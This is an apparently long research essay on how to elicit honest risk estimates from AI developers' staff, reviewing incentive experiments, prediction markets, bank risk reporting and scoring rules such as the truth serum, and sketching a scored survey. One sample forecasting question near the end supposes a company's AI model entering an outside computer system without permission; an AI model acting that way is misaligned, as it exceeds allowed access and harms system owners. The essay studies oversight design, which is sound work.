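Democrats and Republicans in the US often disagree about facts, such as whether inflation rose under a particular president. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tested whether people believe the answers they give or are only showing support for their party. In two experiments, everyone answered factual questions, and some participants earned a small payment for each correct answer. Payment shrank the gap between the parties by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in the other. In the second experiment, some participants could also earn money by admitting they didn't know. The gap among them was about 80% smaller than among participants who weren't offered any payment for their answers.

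A simple model explains why paying for "don't know" helps. Let p be the probability, in a Democrat's own view, that the answer flattering her party is correct. Let c be the pleasure she gets from giving that answer and I the payment for a correct one, both measured against the satisfaction of telling the truth, which counts as 1. She gives the flattering answer if

c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

Suppose an insider thinks the flattering answer has a 20% chance of being correct. Without payment for accuracy, she will give that answer if c is at least 0.6. With a payment of I = 2, c must be at least 1.8. But if she thinks both answers are equally likely to be correct, the threshold for c is zero whatever the payment, because choosing the flattering answer doesn't make her less likely to be correct.

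The Brier rule already pays people to admit uncertainty, so it should discourage cheering at least as well as the payments in these experiments did. The remaining fifth of the gap could be sincere disagreement, or cheering by people who valued it more than the money.

Asking people to be accurate may work without paying them. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reports two national surveys of Americans, each with five questions about the economy. In 2004, 618 people completed the survey, and a random subset could earn $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, 1,511 people completed it. A third of them could earn $2 for each correct answer, and another third earned nothing but saw a message asking them to be as accurate as they could. Both the money and the message significantly narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers.

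Some of this improvement may have come from better thinking rather than more honest reporting. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may guess that it is high because a Republican is president. Prior and colleagues suggest that a reason to be accurate can make her distrust that shortcut and look for a better one. Payment can therefore correct some motivated beliefs, at least those people form on the spot. But an engineer who has worked on a model for months probably formed her view of it long before the auditor asked, so payment may do less to correct it.

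Staff who fill in an unpaid company survey, as sixteen people at Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6, may also answer carelessly or out of loyalty. A few dollars, or just a request to be accurate, would probably improve their answers. But the partisans in these experiments gave up only a small show of loyalty by being accurate. A $2 payment won't persuade an engineer to give an honest answer that would cost her $10,000.

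### Taking a side before reading the evidence

Bargaining experiments come closer to showing motivated belief. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues published one in 1995. Pairs of participants read the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. One took the plaintiff's side and the other the defendant's. Before negotiating, each predicted what a judge had awarded and earned a small bonus for coming within $5,000. The other side never saw the prediction, so participants had nothing to gain by exaggerating it.

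Plaintiffs predicted about $18,500 more than defendants when participants knew their side before reading the file, and about $7,000 more when they learned it afterward. Both groups had the same bonus and the same evidence, so the difference seems to come from reading with a preferred conclusion already in mind. Knowing their sides first also hurt the pairs' bargaining, with 28% failing to settle compared with 6% of the others.

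The bonus was tiny, and a larger one might have made participants read the evidence more fairly. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer could reduce this bias at no cost by getting estimates from engineers who read the test results before they know whether they will be responsible for the launch. However, most of the people who know a model best have had a stake in its launch since they started building it.

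### Investigators who forecast their own trials

Medical researchers know their own clinical trials better than anyone and want them to succeed. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied. Each gave separate probabilities that their trial would find a statistically significant benefit on its main measure, recruit as many patients as planned, and finish on time. Benjamin and colleagues calculated Brier losses for the trials whose outcomes they could establish.

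| | Significant benefit | Full recruitment | Finished on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials scored | 104 | 281 | 536 |
| Average forecast | 59.6% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| How often it happened | 43.3% | 42.7% | 13.4% |
| Brier loss | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Loss from quoting the rate in similar trials | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Miscalibration | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.406 |

The investigators predicted their main results no better than someone who said 50% every time, and they did much worse than that on recruitment and timing.

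The investigators' miscalibration about deadlines was mostly shared optimism. On average, they overstated the chance of finishing on time by 58.8 percentage points, and the square of that figure, 0.346, is 85% of the miscalibration. Someone collecting forecasts who had records like these could remove much of the error by lowering every forecast, but would still learn little about which trials would finish on time, because the forecasts barely separated the punctual trials from the late ones. The investigators were better at predicting which trials would find a benefit.

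The investigators earned nothing for accuracy, so the study cannot show how much payment would have helped. Benjamin and colleagues suspect some carelessness, since at least 94% of the forecasts on each question were multiples of five. They also think some investigators may have hidden doubts to project confidence. But carelessness alone would not produce an average forecast of 72% for something that happened 13% of the time. The investigators must have either believed in their timetables or wanted to look as though they did. With k at $1,000, they would have lost an average of $520 on the question about timing, compared with $140 for quoting the rate in similar trials. That would give an investigator who was pretending a good reason to stop, but it would not help one who sincerely believed in the timetable.

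About 6% of the investigators gave their trial at most a 10% chance of full recruitment. Those who were this pessimistic about recruitment and timing forecast better than their more moderate colleagues. Anyone collecting estimates from insiders should probably take bad news more seriously than good news. Benjamin and colleagues also cite an earlier study of neurology trials in which investigators were no more optimistic about the treatments than independent experts were, so having a stake doesn't always produce a measurable bias.

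These investigators resemble engineers predicting whether their own product will be ready by June. The comparison is weaker for safety because the investigators predicted common successes, not rare failures, though engineers may be as overconfident about their safeguards as investigators are about their timetables. The low response rate also calls for caution, although respondents and non-respondents had broadly similar trials.

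### Employees who bet on company goals

In the mid-2000s, Google rewarded its employees for accuracy by letting all of them trade on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time. They traded in an artificial currency, which Google converted into raffle tickets for prizes worth about $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter. A trader's chance of winning a prize rose in proportion to her holdings, so she had no incentive to take big risks to finish first.

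In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied these trades along with markets at Ford and a large basic materials company. At Google, bets on outcomes that were good for the company were overpriced. The bias was in the markets on whether projects would finish on schedule, which employees could influence most. Markets on product quality and demand showed no significant optimism. Members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades, tended to take the optimistic side, and did not profit from what they knew.

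The Google employees may have been trying to impress management, but some of their optimism was probably sincere. When Google's share price rose by 2%, the prices of good outcomes were 3 to 4 percentage points higher than on an average day, but the effect was gone two days later. Employees who wanted to impress their managers probably had little reason to try harder on days when the shares went up. New hires were also especially optimistic, perhaps because they had not yet learned that Google's deadlines were goals rather than forecasts.

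Employees who kept quiet may have added to the bias. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) suggests that an employee might keep unfavourable news to herself, which would leave prices too high even if everyone who traded was honest. The paper proposes markets that protect traders' privacy. Outsiders may share some of the optimism, since *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals.

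The optimistic bias in Google's market had essentially disappeared by the end of the period that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied. Traders with good records bet against the optimists and made money, while those with poor records were more likely to stop trading. Long-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and more successful than other traders, and most of them did not work on the project they were betting on. The size of the prizes seems to have mattered less than the chance to learn from results.

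The basic materials company's markets showed almost no bias, even though it offered no money and only publicised its most successful traders. But it had hand-picked the traders, and they were betting on things like commodity prices and elections, which they could not control and which did not reflect on their work. This suggests that people can forecast well for recognition alone when they have little stake in the answer.

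Ford's results are harder to interpret. Its market in weekly car sales had a mean squared error 25% lower than that of the company's expert, though this could be chance. Another market, on which new features would appeal to customers, badly overrated features that employees were lukewarm about. The 2013 version of the study treats this as optimism, but at Ford betting on good news always meant buying, so traders may just have preferred buying to selling. The published version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), singles out Google for its optimism bias.

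Employees at Google could also deliver bad news. The company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders bet heavily that it would fail again. One of its leaders drew laughter at a company meeting by saying he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", and he announced changes to the search. Google made the hire that quarter. A developer whose leaders took unwelcome forecasts this well would have less need to pay for honesty.

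To copy the conditions in which Google's traders improved, AI developers could ask staff for frequent forecasts of benchmark results, delays and minor incidents. Staff might well become better calibrated about those, but it is less clear that they would become better calibrated about disasters, which they would get no practice forecasting.

### Banks that report their own risk

Bank regulation also resembles AI policy in that regulators rely on risk figures the banks produce themselves, and a high figure is expensive for the bank. Each bank reports its value-at-risk, here the trading loss it expects to exceed on only one day in 100. The regulator multiplies a ten-day version of this figure by three to set the capital the bank must hold against trading losses. If losses exceed the reported figure on more than four days in a year, the regulator raises the multiplier, up to four.

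This penalty is weaker than it looks. Suppose a bank understates its risk by a quarter. At first it holds only three quarters of the capital it should. If it has so many misses that the regulator raises the multiplier from three to four, it must hold 4 × 0.75, or three times its true risk, the same as an honest bank with few misses. The bank also faces closer supervision, but the multiplier alone never leaves it worse off than if it had been honest.

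*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly records from large banks in the US, Canada and Europe for 2002 to 2013. An accurate bank would average 0.63 misses per quarter. These banks averaged 0.54, but they had far fewer misses than expected in calm years and 1.52 per quarter from 2007 to 2009. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more misses in the next quarter. This estimate accounts for lasting differences between banks and for conditions that affected all of them at once.

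This could still be honest error if a bank's risk models happen to fail when its capital runs short. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the regulator's limit of four misses a year. A bank just over the limit already bears much of the burden of closer supervision, so it has less to lose from further misses. These banks had almost five times as many misses in the next quarter as banks just below the limit. Modelling skill seems unlikely to drop suddenly at the fifth miss, though a bank with five misses may have had a slightly worse model from the start.

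The banks could probably understate their risk without anyone reporting a number they knew was false, because regulators give analysts a lot of discretion over how to estimate each asset's volatility and how far different assets move together. When capital was low, banks' reported risk responded less to recent market volatility. An analyst who treats last month's turmoil as exceptional may be lying or may have persuaded herself, and the regulator cannot tell which from the bank's figures.

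Of these examples, the banks have stakes most like those of AI developers. An AI company near an action threshold has much the same motive as a bank near its capital limit, and its engineers have at least as much discretion in choosing and interpreting tests. However, the bank rules are not a proper scoring rule, and they penalize the company rather than the analyst who made the estimate. The evidence shows that a weak penalty for misses does not keep a firm honest when it is short of capital, but it leaves open whether a well-designed payment to the analyst would work. Unlike AI auditors, bank regulators can also compare a bank's estimate with its losses on every trading day.

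### Developers who misjudge how much AI helps them

AI companies often ask their staff how much faster AI makes them, and experienced programmers can be badly wrong about this. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed a total of 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

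The developers were paid by the hour, not for their forecasts. But Becker and colleagues did offer to pay 88 outside experts for accuracy, and these experts were even further off. The 34 economists predicted that AI would reduce the time by 39%, and the 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%. Each expert estimated the ratio of the time without AI to the time with it, and could earn

$50 × (1 − (true ratio − estimate)²)

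or nothing if this was negative. About a third of the experts could earn up to $100 instead. The true ratio was about 0.84. An expert who expected a 38% reduction would have said 1.61 and earned about $20 of the possible $50.

Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the floor at zero makes this rule improper. Once an estimate is off by more than 1, a larger error doesn't reduce the expert's payment any further. That could distort the reports of very uncertain experts, but it does not explain why two separate groups were wrong in the same direction by almost the same amount. The experts had never worked on these projects, and a $50 payment could not give them that experience, so the comparison with the developers doesn't show that payment made the experts less accurate.

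The developers knew more than their average error suggests. The times they expected tasks to take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. In Brier score terms, they had some discrimination but were badly calibrated, like the trial investigators. They had no obvious financial reason to overrate AI, whereas staff whose employer sells the AI do, so the staff's errors could be larger.

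AI tools have improved a great deal since then, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks that recent models do speed developers up. With AI, developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time and new recruits took 4% less, although neither result ruled out zero effect. METR thinks the true gain was larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they did not want to do by hand.

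This also makes such estimates harder to score. Someone who had paid people to predict the follow-up's result would have scored their forecasts against a number that METR itself considers unreliable. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it, which makes the right answer harder to establish.

METR then surveyed a larger group of 349 technical workers, from February to April 2026, and asked how much AI increased the value and speed of their work. The median answers to its three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median for speed was 3 times. METR paid most of the respondents, but for taking part rather than for accuracy. Seven people reported a tenfold or greater increase on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect what two of them had produced, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

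METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for the error it had found. If so, telling people how wrong others have been may be more effective than paying them for accuracy. But the staff may have corrected too much, or AI may have helped less with their work. They may even have had a stake in giving low estimates, because a researcher whose employer is known for showing that people overestimate AI's benefits could find it awkward to report an enormous benefit.

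### Do AI companies' staff see things differently from outsiders?

Staff at one leading developer do not seem unusually enthusiastic about how much AI raises their productivity. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and on average they reported that AI made them 50% more productive. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would have been without AI in March 2025, and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. A straight line between those figures gives about 1.6 times for August 2025, close to the 1.5 times that Anthropic's staff reported. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different questions and METR's respondents were relying on memory.

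Both groups' estimates could be too high. Anthropic mentions METR's trial as a reason for caution, though it suggests that its staff may have learned to give AI the tasks it does well. Anthropic also reports that its engineers completed 67% more code changes per day after adopting Claude Code, its coding tool. That count is better evidence than an opinion, but engineers can also raise it by splitting their work into smaller changes.

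By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Even people with no shares in the company disagree about what such figures mean. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that AI coding tools must have more than doubled researchers' output if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Kwa notes that colleagues disagree. If an Anthropic engineer gave the same estimate, a sceptic might blame her shares, but someone who owns none can reach it too.

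Forecasts about the future of AI differ much more. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot with eight AI specialists and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments or on forecasting sites. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that the specialists gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become about three times as fast by 2029, compared with 8% from the superforecasters. When asked to assume that AI could outdo human researchers on month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the specialists hardly changed theirs.

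Their forecasts of extreme events did not converge in this way. Participants estimated the chances of four such events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. For every event, the specialists' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast did not close the gap.

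The pilot can't show whether people who work on AI exaggerate its importance or superforecasters haven't understood it. It also doesn't isolate the staff of AI companies, because the organisers chose the specialists for their experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, not for where they worked. The expert panel in METR's 2025 trial did include people from leading AI companies, but the published results combine them with academics. Since the pilot, METR has judged that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026. METR used a different measure, but its judgement makes a low estimate of further acceleration harder to defend. It is much weaker evidence about whether disasters will follow.

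Paying both groups by the Brier rule would not bring their estimates closer together, since it would reward each group for reporting what it already believes. But outcomes could show fairly quickly which group is more accurate. If each of 15 independent events had an 18% chance of happening, the chance that none happened would be only about 5%. The pilot asked about only four events, though, and they may not be independent, because a single upheaval could cause several of them at once.

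## Can estimates be scored without waiting for the outcome?

Someone collecting risk estimates can score each one immediately by comparing it with what other people report. This lets her pay for forecasts of disasters that may be decades away, or that would leave nobody alive to check the forecast. But forecasters paid this way earn the most by predicting other people's answers. That gives them a reason to be honest only if the others are also honest and have roughly the same information. Colleagues at an AI developer may instead share a bias or an interest in reporting a low risk.

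Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 methods for eliciting beliefs without checking the outcome and finds too little evidence to recommend any of them for policy or business yet. Lehmann also advises against them whenever the person asking can check the outcome, because ordinary scoring then makes honest reporting the best choice whatever anyone else reports.

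### Rewarding answers that are more common than people expect

The best-known method is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. The elicitor pays for accurate predictions, which she can check as soon as everyone has replied. She also pays for the answer itself, by the formula

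ln(share who gave that answer / share that people predicted)

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. An answer earns money if it turns out to be more common than people expected. If 30% say yes when people predicted 20%, each yes scores 0.41 and each no scores −0.13, so a minority can beat the majority.

To see why this rewards honesty, suppose an auditor asks a large group of engineers whether their tests of a new model worried them. Everyone starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Tests worry 60% of engineers if the model is dangerous and 20% if it is safe. An engineer whose tests worried her now puts the chance of danger at 75%, so she expects half of her colleagues to say yes. An engineer whose tests went well expects only a third to say yes. The worried engineer therefore expects the group as a whole to underestimate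 how many will say yes, which makes yes the better answer for her.

| | Score for yes | Score for no |
|---|---|---|
| If the model is dangerous | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| If the model is safe | −0.59 | 0.24 |
| Average expected by a worried engineer | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Average expected by an unworried engineer | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both engineers do best by telling the truth if everyone else does too. If each unit of score is worth $1,000, falsely answering "no" costs the worried engineer about $300. The auditor would have to pay about $33,000 per unit to outweigh an outside stake of $10,000.

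The serum works only for questions with a fixed list of answers, so an auditor who wanted probabilities would have to sort them into ranges, such as "below 1%" and "1% to 5%". The resulting scores can be strange. Lehmann describes a survey of energy experts in which forecasts of an 11% to 25% rise in Australian oil prices scored well, as did forecasts of a rise above 50%, but forecasts in between lost points. The original serum also needs a large group of respondents, although later versions work with two or three people.

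### Psychologists who admitted to bad practice

In 2012 Prelec, Leslie John and George Loewenstein published a study that used the serum in an anonymous survey asking psychologists how often they engaged in ten questionable research practices. They emailed 5,964 academics at major US universities, and 2,155 responded. They told one group that the researchers would donate to a charity of each respondent's choice, and would donate more if the answers scored as truthful under the serum. For the control group, the donation did not depend on the answers.

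| Practice | Admitted it, control group | Admitted it, serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving some of a study's measures out of the paper | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

After a correction for testing ten practices, only the increases for stopping early and for unexpected findings were statistically significant. The serum tended to have a larger effect on practices that respondents found harder to defend, where one would expect the most lying.

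However, the researchers told respondents only that truthful answers would score better, not how the scoring worked. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and concludes that it reliably makes answers more accurate, with or without a working formula behind it. The promise was also doubtful in this survey, because the serum rewards honesty only if other people are honest, and the researchers asked respondents to estimate how many offenders would deny what they had done. AI engineers would probably look up the formula and notice this problem.

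Other experiments suggest that such a promise can keep people honest even when they are paid a little to lie. Ray Weaver and Prelec showed people a list of names, some of them invented, and paid some participants for every name they claimed to recognize. Telling these participants that they would earn more by being honest removed nearly all the false claims that the payment had added. In one experiment, false claims fell even though the researchers made no such promise and only showed participants their scores as they went along. That is better evidence for the serum itself. But in a study of charitable donations by Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee, the promise worked only on women and on inexperienced participants, and overall it worked no better than a warning about the bias.

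Peer betting is a simpler method in which respondents reveal their answers through bets on what others will say. It has been easier to test because researchers can explain it fully. According to Lehmann, peer betting raised the number of people who admitted breaking safety guidance on infectious disease by 10%, but a very similar method had no effect in another study.

### Using a trusted stand-in for the outcome

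Proxy scoring keeps the Brier rule but replaces the outcome with a stand-in, such as the average estimate of an expert panel. If a forecaster reports r and the stand-in is q, her loss is (r − q)². She doesn't know q when she reports, so she minimizes her expected loss by reporting the value she expects q to take. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, prove that this makes her honest only if the stand-in is unbiased, meaning that the value she expects it to take equals her own probability for the event. An unbiased stand-in can still be too high or too low on any one question.

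Suppose an engineer has found a fault and believes the risk is 20%, but expects the panel, which has not heard of the fault, to say 2%. She does best by reporting 2%. With the score stake k at $100,000, reporting 20% would cost her $3,240, and raising k would increase this penalty for honesty.

Witkowski and colleagues tried the method on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world events. In place of each real outcome, they used the forecasters' average forecast, pushed away from 50%. They estimate that after 30 questions, proxy scores picked the better of two forecasters 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better, probably because luck has such a large effect on scores based on a few outcomes. These results suggest that the method can identify good forecasters, but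 they don't show that it would keep anyone honest, because the forecasters had not been working for proxy scores.

An auditor should also be careful about pushing averages away from 50% when the risk is low. The formula in this test turns an average of 10% into 1.2%, so an engineer who understood the formula would report 1.2%. Witkowski and colleagues explain that the adjustment makes sense when forecasters have different evidence but should disappear when they all have the same evidence, as close colleagues often do.

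For rare events, a stand-in has an advantage over an outcome because it is a probability and not just 0 or 1, so an auditor could square the gap in powers of ten instead of percentage points. The penalty for reporting 0.1% against a stand-in of 1% would then be the same as for reporting 1% against 10%. Lehmann reports that even with ordinary squared error, proxy scoring beat simply asking for estimates and did about as well as the Brier rule in an experiment on low-probability events by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues.

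### Predicting what another group will predict

In reciprocal scoring, two groups forecast separately, and each person earns more the closer she comes to the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this in *Reciprocal Scoring* with 1,284 people recruited online. The participants forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes on accuracy, measured by squared error. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win the same prizes by lottery.

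The table shows each group's median error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations. Lower is better.

| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Both kinds of scoring were clearly better than no scoring, and scoring against outcomes was slightly but significantly better across the whole range. These results are encouraging, but the participants were ordinary people predicting a panel they had reason to trust. As Lehmann points out, that is closer to proxy scoring than to two equal groups predicting each other. The participants also had nothing to gain from giving a particular answer.

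In August 2020 Karger and colleagues ran a version with two separate teams. About two dozen forecasters with excellent records estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how thirteen policies would change that number. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. But they underestimated the death toll. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The scoring could not have revealed this error, because forecasters who shared it scored well.

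In an anonymous survey afterward, 12 of the 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by 15% on average.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for existential risks, where feedback on accuracy comes too slowly to be useful. The COVID-19 forecasts are a reason to be cautious about treating forecasters' agreement on such risks as evidence of accuracy.

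### How colleagues can settle on a false number

Suppose sixteen engineers all believe that a risk is 10%, and the auditor pays each one more the closer her estimate is to the average of the others' estimates. They all earn the full payment if they all report 10%, but also if they all report 0 or any other number. Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium, meaning that no engineer can gain by changing her report alone. If they all own shares and want the release to go ahead, they will probably prefer to report 0.

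Scoring colleagues against one another can penalize the only honest person in the group. If everyone else has settled on reporting 0, an engineer who honestly reports 10% loses $1,000 at a k of $100,000. Under the ordinary Brier rule, she would expect to lose $1,000 more by reporting 0 than by reporting 10%.

The truth serum has a similar weakness. If every engineer gave the opposite of her true answer and predicted that the others would do the same, the payments would be the same as for honest answers. Lehmann concludes that no method of this kind can completely rule out collusion.

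People found these equilibria in an experiment by Alice Gao and colleagues. Online workers played a simple game in which their pay depended on how their reports compared with other players', and they soon began coordinating on false reports that paid more than honest ones. A control group on flat pay was more truthful. The game made coordination easy, because the workers played many rounds and could see what each combination of reports would earn. But engineers who sit together and answer the same survey every quarter could coordinate even more easily.

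Collusion can also pay when the auditor does wait for the outcome. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, give the example of three experts who believe that the chance of rain is 40%, 50% and 90%. If they all report the average, 60%, their combined Brier loss falls by 0.14 whether or not it rains. At a k of $100,000, they can share a certain profit of $14,000. This works because the combined loss of n forecasters with an average report m is

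n(m − x)² + the sum of their squared distances from m

and reporting the average removes the second part whatever x turns out to be. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Eliciting Probabilities*, trace the observation to the 1980s. Later work showed that every strictly proper scoring rule has the same problem if it pays people separately.

The main harm to an auditor of AI risk is that she no longer sees disagreement. If three engineers believe the risk is 2%, 5% and 20%, they can all report 9% and share a guaranteed gain of $1,860. The 9% is still the correct average of their beliefs, but the auditor never learns that one of them put the risk at 20%, and she can't build a record of which engineer is most accurate.

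Neyman and Roughgarden found a payment rule that removes this sure profit. Each expert receives her own Brier payment minus a multiple of what the average of the others' estimates would have earned, with a small adjustment. For two experts the multiple is 1, which gives the same zero-sum scoring that Hudson proposes. For sixteen it is 15², or 225. At a k of $100,000 and an average near 10%, a one-percentage-point change in her colleagues' average would change an engineer's pay after an incident by about $400,000, which is hardly practical for a contract. The rule also doesn't offset an outside stake.

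If the auditor needs only the group's best estimate, she could stop trying to keep its members apart. Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying a group according to its joint Brier score, which gives members a reason to share what they know.

### What disinterested outsiders repair

Adding honest outsiders can remove the false equilibria. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could agree on a careless answer as easily as a careful one. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the work and reports what she finds, the other two can win only by doing the same.

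The earlier formula for shading shows how many outsiders an auditor needs. Suppose each insider loses b per unit of reported risk, and the auditor scores her against an average in which outsiders have a share w. The outsiders honestly report p, and the insiders all report r. Each insider does best by reporting b/(2k) less than the average she expects, so

r = wp + (1 − w)r − b/(2k)

which gives

r = p − b/(2kw)

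If the insiders have no outside stake, b is zero and they report p, however few outsiders there are. If they do have a stake, they shade their reports more as the outsiders' share shrinks. In the table, everyone believes the risk is 30%, each reported percentage point costs an insider $100, and k is $100,000.

| Outsiders' share of the average | Insiders report |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 90% | 24.4% |
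| 50% | 20% |
| 25% | 10% |
| None | 0 |

A panel of only outsiders limits shading to five points, the same as scoring against the real outcome does. If half the panel are insiders, each insider shades her estimate for her own benefit, then shades it further because she expects her colleagues to shade theirs.

In this formula, p is what the outsiders believe. If the insiders know of a fault and believe the risk is 20%, while the outsiders haven't heard of it and say 2%, the insiders will report 2% or less. The auditor wanted to ask insiders because they know things that outsiders don't, but this payment gives them no reason to reveal those things.

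Karger and colleagues expect large teams to reduce the problem. If each of the fifty people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. But with sixteen engineers split into two teams of eight, that chance is 43%, and there may be faults that only one tester knows about. The auditor could instead give the outsiders the test results before they forecast. This helps if she can get the results directly, but if the engineers choose what to pass on, those with an outside stake may leave out the fault.

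### A fee for AI developers based on a survey

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes using the truth serum on AI developers. The government would insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers, and would require them to pay a fee each time they train a model above a certain size. The fee would depend on the estimated risk, giving developers a reason to make their models safer. To estimate the risk, the government would regularly survey experts, including the developers, and use the truth serum to set the payment for their answers. Trout argues that developers could then reveal what their private information implies about risk without revealing the information itself.

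A developer would like to report a low risk and so pay a low fee. One of Trout's answers is to make the serum's payments much larger. If understating the risk saved a developer $10 million and the odds were the same as in the worried engineer's case, the government would have to pay about $33 million per unit of score.

Trout also suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee. This is cheaper and removes the direct reason to understate the risk. However, the estimate would still affect competitors' fees, so the developer would gain by exaggerating it. Trout counts on this rivalry to make it hard for developers to agree on low answers, and would also fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. But the same rivalry could push estimates above what developers actually believe.

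Trout would have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, so that respondents expect honesty from one another. This should work against collusion, but it weakens the reward for inside knowledge. If only a few respondents know about a fault, their answers barely change how common a high estimate is. The payments would also presumably go to the company, so the engineer who drafted its answer would still have a reason to please her managers.

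Trout would bar participants from surveying experts shortly before the official survey, because the serum relies on people using their own evidence to predict what others will say. Public statements could also interfere. Evan Hubinger, for example, has put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, and other respondents could base their predictions on that figure. But no government should forbid researchers from making such statements.

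No AI developer is known to have tried the truth serum, reciprocal scoring or proxy scoring on its staff's risk estimates. Lehmann's review lists surveys of researchers, offenders, energy experts and people answering philosophical questions, but none of AI developers. Trout is confident in the theory but acknowledges that the serum needs more testing.

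## What would a sound scored elicitation at an AI developer look like, and how could outsiders check it?

A sound scored elicitation would pay staff by the Brier rule on events whose outcomes will be known within a year, hide their names from their employer, and publish enough of their answers for outsiders to check for deliberately skewed estimates. The example here is set in 2027 at an imaginary, publicly traded developer. It involves forty staff and twenty outsiders and costs about $4 million. Staff who own shares would still have reason to understate the most sensitive risks by two or three percentage points.

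### Thirty questions that settle and three that may not

The elicitor is a nonprofit with no shares in the company. In January it asks everyone the same questions.

| Subject | Questions | Score stake k |
|---|---|---|
| The outside world | 10 | $500 each |
| Company housekeeping | 10 | $500 each |
| Sensitive company matters | 10 | $5,000 each |
| Catastrophes | 3 | Not scored |

Staff can answer housekeeping questions better than outsiders and have no reason to answer them falsely. An example is whether the company will replace its expenses software by September. These questions show how much inside knowledge alone improves the accuracy of staff answers.

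Each respondent writes in a percentage and states how many hours they have spent using the company's latest model. After reviewing the Opus 4.6 survey, METR asked for this kind of detail, more respondents, and neutral wording. It especially doubted that staff could judge the upper limits of a model they had barely used.

Here are three of the questions, with the rules for settling them:

- "Will at least three of these five rival developers publish a new or amended safety framework between 1 January and 30 June 2027?" The question names the five companies. The panel that settles the questions saves a copy of each framework on both dates and compares them. A change counts if it alters a commitment, but not if it only corrects a typing error.
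- "Will any of the company's models enter an outside computer system without the owner's permission between 1 January and 30 June 2027?" Tests count as well as ordinary use. Exploiting a flaw or using someone's password counts, but reading a public web page doesn't. The panel settles the question on 30 November, after reading the company's incident records and a random sample of its logs, because the company may not discover an incident for months.
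- "Will the company's models improve at least twice as fast between 1 January and 30 September 2027 as between March 2024 and October 2025?" The panel receives the benchmarks, the formula and the code before anyone makes a forecast. A result of 1.99 counts as a no.

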